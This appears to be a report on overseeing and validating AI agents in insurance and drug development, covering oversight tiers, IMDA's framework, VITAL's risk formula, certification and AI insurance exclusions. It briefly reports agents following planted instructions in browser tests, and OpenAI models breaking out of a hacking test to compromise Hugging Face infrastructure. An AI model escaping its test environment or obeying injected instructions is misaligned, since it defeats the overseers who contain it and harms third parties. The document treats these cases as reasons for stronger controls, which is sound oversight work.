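| Oversight | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves the approach before the agent writes code, then approves the release | The code affects a function that needs human oversight | Lowering the threshold for approving a loan |
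| The agent writes and tests the code; a person approves the release | The code affects customers directly, or affects them indirectly and involves personal data or an irreversible change | Adding a date filter to a banking app |
| The code goes live automatically, with monitoring | None of the other rules applies | Making an internal testing tool retry after a failure |

At every level, the firm keeps the classification, a record of how the agent produced the code, test results and monitoring data. When a person approves the release, the firm also records who approved it. For the most sensitive work, it also records the reviewer's reasons and any changes they made.

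The software applies the customer rules before it checks whether a classification is uncertain, and this order creates a flaw. If the classification of an internal change is uncertain, a person must approve both the approach and the release, but if the classification of a change that directly affects customers is equally uncertain, a person may need to approve only the release. This contradicts Kang's claim that higher risk never leads to less oversight. Checking for uncertainty first would fix the flaw.

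The rules also leave a gap for irreversible internal changes. A script that permanently deletes old claim files, much like Stolyarov's example, could go live automatically if the firm had not recorded a link to a regulated function. Kang intends automatic release only for work that is low-risk on every count, but the rules do not ensure this. Sending every irreversible change to a person would close the gap.

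A firm can move a type of work to a lighter level of oversight after at least 20 clean releases in a row, with no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5% and approval from compliance staff. Even if 5% of changes were faulty, there would be a 36% chance of 20 in a row without a fault. A reviewer who approved everything would also keep the rejection rate low, so careless review could help justify less oversight. A single anomaly is enough to move work to a stricter level.

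Kang estimates that firms using this oversight would keep about 91% of the speed that coding agents reach without it. The estimate is based on assumptions about the mix of tasks and the delay at each level, not on data from firms that use the scheme.

### Singapore's more flexible approach

Singapore launched IMDA's framework in January 2026, according to the digital ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but firms remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains.

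Kang provides fixed rules, while IMDA lists factors that affect how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do, and leaves firms to weigh them. IMDA's approach suits a wider range of agents, but two insurers could assess the same claims agent differently. Kang's rules would assign the same level to identical descriptions, although a wrong description could still send risky work to the wrong level. IMDA also recommends human approval when an agent does something unusual, such as opening a database outside its normal work. An insurer could sensibly combine the two, with fixed gates for payments and refusals and extra review for unusual behaviour.

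Dayos, a software firm described in IMDA's framework, applies its own three levels to IT help requests. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Insurers should also consider keeping some work away from agents.

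Dayos assigns these levels partly by whether a person can realistically review each step, which is not among Imsirovic's or Kang's factors. But it also classes requests for access to systems as fully reversible, even though withdrawing access granted by mistake does not undo the disclosure of medical files someone has already read.

### Controls on a burst-pipe claim

An insurer could apply these controls to a AUD 8,000 burst-pipe claim as follows. The AUD 500 limit is only an example:

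| Step | What runs alone and what waits | What the system logs | What staff can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather documents | Runs alone with read-only access | Each document and its version | Add what is missing and rerun |
| Check cover | A "covered" finding runs alone; a handler decides any refusal | Policy version, clauses used, handler's reasons | Change the finding before the letter goes out; reopen the claim afterwards |
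| Estimate the repair | Runs alone, but produces only a draft figure | Invoices, prices and changes | Correct the figure before payment |
| Screen for fraud | Scoring runs alone; a person decides whether to hold the claim | Score, model version and reason for any delay | Remove the flag, but not the delay |
| Change bank details | Waits for a person to confirm them with the customer | Old and new details, and who approved | Restore the old details before payment |
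| Pay | Runs alone up to AUD 500 if it pays the claim in full and stays within the daily limit; otherwise waits | Payee, amount, approval and bank confirmation | Cancel before release; afterwards, ask the bank to recall it |
| Write to the customer | Requests for documents run alone; refusals wait | The exact text and when it went out | Send a correction |

The agent can decide without immediate approval that the policy covers the leak, because a person will check the claim before paying the AUD 8,000. It cannot refuse a claim alone, because a refused claim never reaches that check. It may pay a claim alone only if it pays in full. If it offered AUD 450 for a carpet worth AUD 2,000, the payment would be below the limit, but the customer would lose AUD 1,550.

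The handler does not need a separate prompt for every step. One review of the original policy, photos and invoices could cover the finding, the estimate and the payment, provided the agent cannot change any of them afterwards.

### Evidence that the controls work

Imsirovic wants insurers to show more than a policy document in four areas: their inventory of AI systems, testing and monitoring, human oversight, and controls on suppliers and agents. For human oversight, he asks for a real example, which would be most useful if it included the agent's proposal, the document that changed the handler's mind, and what the insurer did about similar claims.

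An insurer may never have needed its stop switch, so it would have to rehearse using it. Staff could start a run of false payments in a copy of the system, then measure how long it takes someone to notice, stop the agent and reverse its changes. They should also check that handlers can process the waiting claims.

Researchers have tested approval gates on people and found mixed results, as described earlier. Permissions and payment limits are mostly conventional software, so a firm can test them by attempting forbidden actions. IMDA reports tests by Google and Singapore government agencies in which an agent using a web browser sometimes followed planted instructions to visit arbitrary sites. These results support restricting which sites an agent can reach, but the tests did not measure how well such restrictions work.

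The recommendations for rollback, stop switches, supplier notice and graduated oversight rest more on judgement. Imsirovic gave an analyst's view, Kang had no data from real use, and the company examples in IMDA's framework are accounts of practice, not controlled trials. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many AI monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. A stop switch is still worth having because it can limit a loss that other controls miss, but an insurer should not rely on an untested switch to justify letting an agent make larger payments on its own.

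## Validation before release and outside assurance

Tests of permissions, stop switches and reviewers each produce some evidence, but a company must still decide whether the combined evidence justifies releasing an agent. In November 2026, Burugupalli and colleagues published VITAL (Validation by Intended use, Traceability, Autonomy and Lifecycle evidence), which they designed for that decision in drug development. A company applies VITAL to its own agent. Auditors, certifiers and liability insurers can add an outside judgement, although some of them also have products or services to sell.

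### Where VITAL comes from

VITAL is based on a review of 113 sources, 72 of them journal or conference papers. Research on agents in clinical trials is so scarce that many of the sources concern other parts of healthcare or other regulated software. Ninety-eight sources discussed models that change over time, but only five discussed limits on autonomy and approval gates, so little published research supports VITAL's advice on approval gates.

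In early 2026, the team also interviewed 18 specialists for 30 to 45 minutes each. Technical staff put more weight on permissions and logs, while clinical and governance staff cared more about who would be accountable and what evidence they would need before signing off. Confidentiality agreements keep the transcripts private, so outsiders can't check the summary against what people said.

The team compared seven groups of rules and standards, including Part 11 and the draft of Annex 22. It found that they cover intended use, risk classification, data quality, monitoring and change control well, but are much weaker on issues specific to agents. They don't set minimum requirements for limiting an agent's autonomy, controlling its tools, securing hand-offs, reconstructing its steps or testing its behaviour in realistic scenarios.

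### The four layers

VITAL starts with the context of use, which must include prohibited actions and the points where the agent has to hand over to a person. The company scores the agent's risk at this stage. In the second layer, it sets up eight basic controls, such as restricted permissions, data governance and supplier management. The third layer tests five kinds of behaviour: planning, tool use, retrieval of evidence, coordination between agents, and interaction with people. The fourth assembles ten kinds of evidence, from the test results to the monitoring plan.

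Burugupalli and colleagues also want a short record of the decision, because a failed test can be overlooked in a long file. The record lists the claims that had to be true for the company to approve the agent, the evidence against them, and the changes that would reopen the decision. For example, a company might approve a site-selection agent on condition that an experienced clinician checks the entry criteria. If the clinician left and nobody replaced them, the record would show that the approval no longer held.

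### The ladder and the formula

The risk score starts from a ladder with ten levels:

| Level | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds information | Searches a trial protocol |
| 2 | Summarises it | Extracts the visit schedule |
| 3 | Points out patterns without ranking them | Notes that visits are unusually frequent |
| 4 | Applies fixed rules | Scores feasibility against set thresholds |
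| 5 | Recommends, and a person decides | Suggests ways to make a trial more feasible |
| 6 | Recommends using changing information from several sources | Ranks sites by staffing and competing trials |
| 7 | Carries out pre-approved actions | Sends follow-up messages to sites |
| 8 | Plans and carries out steps towards a goal | Works through open findings from site monitoring |
| 9 | Balances competing goals | Trades speed of enrolment against quality |
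| 10 | Changes its own decision rules over time | Updates its own feasibility scoring |

An assessor can use a half-step when an agent falls between two levels. The level, A, is then multiplied by three other numbers to give the risk score, R:

R = A × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

| Multiplier | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Easy to reverse | Partly reversible | Difficult to reverse | Not used |
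| Transparency | Transparent | Partly explainable | Hard to explain or contest | Not used |
| Patient impact | None plausible | Indirect | Affects who is eligible | Direct care or a safety-critical action |

A score below 5 is low risk. Scores from 5 up to 10 are moderate, from 10 up to 20 high, from 20 up to 35 very high, and above 35 critical. Where patients are closely involved, a minimum class applies regardless of the score. An agent that affects eligibility is at least high risk, and one that affects direct care is at least very high. An agent that affects direct care and is at level 7 or above is critical. The class determines how much testing, documentation and monitoring the company must do.

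### Three agents scored

AstraZeneca built an agentic system that studies how common a disease is and how doctors treat it. A planner breaks down the research question, and other components define the group of patients, query databases, run the statistics and write the report. The system plans its own steps towards a goal, so it starts at level 8. Staff can easily reject and rerun an analysis, and the system leaves a record they can reproduce, so reversibility and transparency both count as 1. The results could indirectly influence which treatments the company develops, which gives 1.25 for patient impact:

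8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10

That is the lowest score in the high class, so testers would run the same analysis repeatedly, try to reproduce the agent's numbers, feed it malformed data, plant hidden instructions, and try to make it break out of its restricted environment.

For tools used in direct patient care, the minimum classes matter more than the calculated score. A tool that recommends a dose to a doctor, who decides whether to follow it, would score 5 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 15 if it is transparent and its advice is easy to withdraw. That score is in the high class, but the rule for direct care raises it to very high. A tool that only looked up doses would score 3, and the same rule would raise it from low to very high.

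An insurer's agent that pays approved types of claim gives a third example, although it isn't one of the cases in the paper. It carries out pre-approved actions, which is level 7. Banks can recall some payments, and staff can partly explain the agent's choices, so both of those multipliers could be 1.25. Using 1.5 for the harm to a customer gives:

7 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.5 = 16.4

This would be high risk, but the number is only an illustration. Burugupalli and colleagues require anyone who applies the method in another regulated sector to redefine the harm multiplier and recalibrate the thresholds. An insurer would have to decide, for example, whether losing the money for a new roof should have a multiplier of 1.5 or 3. With a multiplier of 3, the minimum class for a level 7 agent would be critical.

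### Testing the whole path

VITAL extends validation from the final answer to the whole path behind it, including the agent's plan, the documents it retrieved, its tool calls, its hand-offs and the points where people approved something. In one of the paper's examples, an agent correctly notices that a trial is enrolling too slowly but attributes this to the hospitals when the entry criteria are the problem. A manager could find that report convincing and pay for extra sites, which would struggle to enroll patients under the same criteria.

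An agent can complete a task in many sound ways, so testers check whether it used authorised sources, stayed within its limits and reached a stable conclusion over repeated runs. They cannot test every possible sequence of steps, so Burugupalli and colleagues recommend testing a mixture of common cases, borderline cases, cases with missing or conflicting data, and rare failures that would do serious harm. AI graders can help review the large number of outputs, but experts should still judge those that influence a trial. Reviewing an agent's steps is slow, and nobody has yet measured how much time it adds.

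The company must also test the human review. The tests should cover reviewers' workload, whether people can override the agent in practice, and whether the pause and stop controls still work late in a long run. VITAL does not set the share of errors that reviewers must catch, so the company would need to set its own. It could leave information about a hospital's current capacity out of some test runs, as in the lost hand-off described earlier, and count how often reviewers notice the omission.

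### Risk before counting the reviewer

Like the NAIC's draft supplement, VITAL has companies score risk before counting safeguards, and it treats human review as a safeguard. An insurer would have to plan the tests that this score requires before assessing how much its claims handlers' review reduces the risk.

The level on the ladder should also reflect what the agent could do if a control failed, not just what its instructions allow. An agent that is supposed to only draft payments but holds the credentials for the payment system belongs at level 7. Removing the credentials would lower its level, which gives the insurer a reason to remove them. Burugupalli and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI's models, during an internal test of hacking ability, exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.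 They conclude that companies should validate the test environment too.

The worked examples don't fully follow the principle. The definition of level 5 assumes that a person decides. The site-selection system gets the lowest reversibility multiplier because people can review and reject its rankings before any site opens, so human review lowers the score after all. The low multiplier could be defended because a ranking is easy to discard before anyone acts on it, but this offers no protection if reviewers accept every ranking. Treating the rankings as difficult to reverse would raise the system's score from 6.9 to 10.3 and its class from moderate to high.

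### Ranks treated as quantities

The ladder ranks agents, but it does not measure how much riskier one level is than the next. Multiplying the levels requires such a measure. Moving from level 1 to level 2, from searching a document to summarising it, doubles the score. Moving from level 9 to level 10, where an agent starts rewriting its own decision rules, raises it by only 11%, though few people would think this change matters less.

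The multipliers are also a matter of choice. Burugupalli and colleagues say they picked values that would spread the examples across the classes, and they tested how much the choice mattered:

| System | Original multipliers | Wider spread | Narrower spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease and treatment analysis | 10.0, high | 10.8, high | 8.8, moderate |
| Site selection | 6.9, moderate | 7.4, moderate | 6.1, moderate |
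| Enrolment forecasts and rescue plans | 11.7, high | 14.8, high | 8.0, moderate |
| Trial design | 30.4, very high | 33.5, very high | 17.6, high |

Site selection always scored lowest and trial design highest, but with the narrower spread three of the four systems dropped a class. The team responds that organisations should calibrate the multipliers themselves, and describes the formula as a decision aid. It also concedes that the factors may interact, since an unexplained action is worse when nobody can undo it. These caveats are reasonable, but a company that can set its own multipliers can also set them so that its agent avoids the more expensive tests. A quality department should set the multipliers before anyone scores an agent.

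### Who made it and who has tested it

AstraZeneca funded the work, and most of the team work for companies that use agents, sell them or supply the computing behind them. These companies would benefit from a validation method that regulators accept. Two of the four examples are real AstraZeneca systems, but the paper doesn't provide the code or data an outsider would need to check the scores. The other two are illustrations. None of this makes the method wrong, and people who build such systems know where those systems fail. But the paper only reports how the team would classify and test the four systems, and doesn't say how many faults the tests found.

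No one has shown that two assessors would give the same agent the same score, and the paper's own examples suggest they might not. The paper rates the enrolment system as having an indirect impact on patients because its advice could affect who has access to a trial, but it rates site selection as having none, although site selection affects access too. An assessor who thought site selection influenced eligibility would have to class it as high risk.

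Burugupalli and colleagues plan a 12- to 18-month study of three to five agents at AstraZeneca and IQVIA. It may measure agreement between assessors, the time a decision takes compared with ordinary validation, and the share of known failures that the tests detect. They also suggest changing a model, a tool or the position of an approval gate, without telling assessors which changes matter, to see whether they respond to the right ones. This would be a good test, and the results would be more convincing if the assessors came from a company that had no part in designing VITAL.

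Until then, the formula is useful mainly for starting a discussion about which agents need the most scrutiny. The advice to test the path, the permissions and the reviewers does not depend on the formula.

### Audits and certificates

A customer who buys an agent cannot easily repeat all this work and may prefer to rely on an outside certificate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares four standards and frameworks: ISO 42001 from the International Organization for Standardization, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), STAR for AI from the Cloud Security Alliance, and AIUC-1 from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC).

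| | Certificate available | How often it changes | Set performance scores to pass | What it requires on invented content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | Yes | Probably every five years | No | Nothing specific |
| NIST framework | No | Every few years | No | Recommends safeguards |
| STAR for AI | Yes | Unknown | No | A general check on outputs |
| AIUC-1 | Yes | Quarterly | Yes | Specific safeguards and outside tests |

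AIUC-1 comes out well in this comparison, and the paper's lead author works for the company that owns it. The paper discloses this in a footnote and says other co-authors checked the section for fairness. The comparison also includes its drawbacks, such as the burden on companies of following a standard that changes every three months.

An ISO 42001 certificate mostly shows that a company has a system for managing AI. For AIUC-1, testers also attack the agent itself. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* reports that certification involves thousands of scenarios derived from real incidents, with new tests at least quarterly. That frequency suits agents whose models change often. But this description is from a certified company's announcement, which doesn't include the number of agents that fail.

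Qualified auditors have also become available only recently. According to the audit firm Sensiba, the US accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO 42001 in September 2024. Britain has more than 500 AI assurance firms by some estimates, but Trout and colleagues report that few if any hold certificates from the national accreditation service.

VITAL sensibly accepts outside tests as evidence only if they match the company's intended use and the version of the agent it will run, are still current, and support a specific claim. Suppose an insurer buys a voice agent that passed its tests while answering customers' questions, and then lets it approve claims. Those tests may still be good evidence that the agent resists hidden instructions, but they provide little evidence about whether it can read a policy exclusion and none about the insurer's own claims handlers.

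#### When the certifier also sells insurance

AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to provide insurance, audits and certification for agents (Fortune, 2025). ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, says certification under AIUC's standard allowed insurers to write AI-specific cover for its agents for the first time (Insurtech Insights, *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*).

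A company that writes a standard, certifies against it and sells the related insurance has a reason to pass its customers. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, because the issuers whose securities they rated paid their fees. Trout and colleagues argue that selling insurance gives the certifier a reason to be strict, since an insurer loses money if it covers careless firms. This is a fair point, but the strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss the certifier bears itself. The certifier also collects fees immediately, while a serious claim may take years to arrive.

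Insurers have improved safety before. American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with fires caused by electrical equipment, and its mark became a common condition for selling appliances. An AI agent can change overnight, however, so certifying it once gives less assurance than certifying an appliance. More recently, a survey of German businesses found that losses from cyberattacks rose by about 70% over four years among insured firms, compared with about 250% across the economy. Insurers' security requirements may have helped, but careful firms may also be more likely to buy insurance and to qualify for it.

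### Why some insurers exclude AI

Liability insurance pays when a company has to compensate someone it has harmed. An insurer that uses agents on claims needs this cover because a customer could sue it over a wrongful refusal. Much of the present cover is "silent", meaning that the policy doesn't mention AI and so may pay for an AI system's mistakes. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was silent as of March 2026. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that existing cyber or property policies may also cover business a company loses when an AI logistics system fails.

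Insurers have started to close this gap. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for the industry, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the broadest removes general liability cover for injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Verisk's definition includes any model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, whether it is a chatbot that drafts emails or an agent that pays claims.

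The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for directors' liability, professional liability and fiduciary policies. It excludes claims arising from the insured company's use of AI and from its policies and procedures for AI. A company with this exclusion might have no cover if its customers alleged that staff had approved an AI agent's refusals without reading them.

It is unclear how widely insurers use these wordings. US regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms insurers have filed, but an insurer can file a form and never use it. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have moved from discussing exclusions to implementing them. In July, however, Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's versions, did not know how many insurers had adopted them. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may also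 reduce cover by changing definitions or adding questions to the application form, which a buyer could easily overlook.

#### Hard to price, and likely to fail together

Insurers usually set prices from past losses, but AI agents have little loss history. By the time an insurer has collected several years of claims, its customers will be using different models. Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, adds that agents leave a thin audit trail and don't behave the same way each time, which makes it hard to establish what caused a loss.

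Many customers could also have losses at the same time. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one faulty update could produce claims from thousands of customers in the same week. An insurer can normally rely on most of its customers not having an accident at once. Lam defends exclusions on the grounds that without them, underwriters might refuse to insure a company at all.

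Professional liability policies raise a different problem because insurers designed them for human error, as a Lloyd's Market Association report summarised by Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan points out. Chubb is less concerned in *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, which treats AI as something that multiplies existing risks. Chubb reasons that a chatbot leaking personal data is still a privacy incident.

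This works well for a data leak but less well for losses that fit no existing category. A report by the broker Lockton Re (2026) and Armilla AI, which provides AI insurance, gives the example of a chatbot that promises customers warranties the company never offered. Captive International's *Lockton Re warns that AI is reshaping insured risks* explains that nobody hacked the system or acted maliciously, so the loss could fall outside both cyber and liability cover. Both firms would gain from demand for new policies, but the gap they describe is plausible. An insurer's AI agent could create the same problem by wrongly promising to pay for flood damage.

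### What an underwriter should ask

Some insurers would rather price AI risk than exclude it. Francis-Pike and colleagues report that some are considering cover tailored to how well a company governs its AI. AI-specific policies already offer limits of up to $50 million, although Trout and colleagues describe them as expensive, scarce and often narrow.

Their paper, whose co-authors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali, recommends that underwriters ask, among other things, whether an agent deals with customers, how autonomous it is, whether it recommends actions or executes them, and how much human oversight it has. Ideally, the applicant would also supply override rates. This advice doesn't show how many underwriters ask such questions today. The insurance broker Lockton warned in November that autonomous transactions could change underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become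 less effective (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*).

Underwriters may be too trusting of their customers' management of AI risk. Nearly half of the Lloyd's market underwriters surveyed thought their customers managed this risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in a separate survey reported mature governance of autonomous agents. Those businesses may differ from the underwriters' customers, and underwriters may have turned away the worst applicants, but Trout and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the gap.

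An override rate would be a poor basis for a discount because a company could raise it by having staff make trivial corrections. Underwriters would learn more from the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, measured by someone the applicant doesn't employ.

Insurers could use such a result directly to set the premium. Trout and colleagues propose a pricing formula that starts by multiplying the size of a typical loss by its probability and the amount of use. Multiplying these makes sense because they are real quantities, unlike the levels on VITAL's ladder. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 claims a year, and one in 10,000 leads to a liability loss averaging AUD 20,000. The expected cost is AUD 200,000 a year. With a 20% profit margin, the premium would be AUD 250,000 before adjustments for the type of system, the sector and the risk of simultaneous losses. If tests showed that human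 review would prevent half of those losses, the premium would fall to AUD 125,000, and the saving would help to pay the reviewers.

Cover also depends on what the company can show after a loss. If a policy excludes failures of the underlying model, someone has to establish whether the model or the company's own configuration caused the harm. Trout and colleagues suggest that an investigator may need to rerun the same prompts on the bare model and check what the agent retrieved. A company that logged only its final approvals could not supply the prompts or retrieval records, and might end up in a dispute with its insurer over an error that neither can reconstruct.
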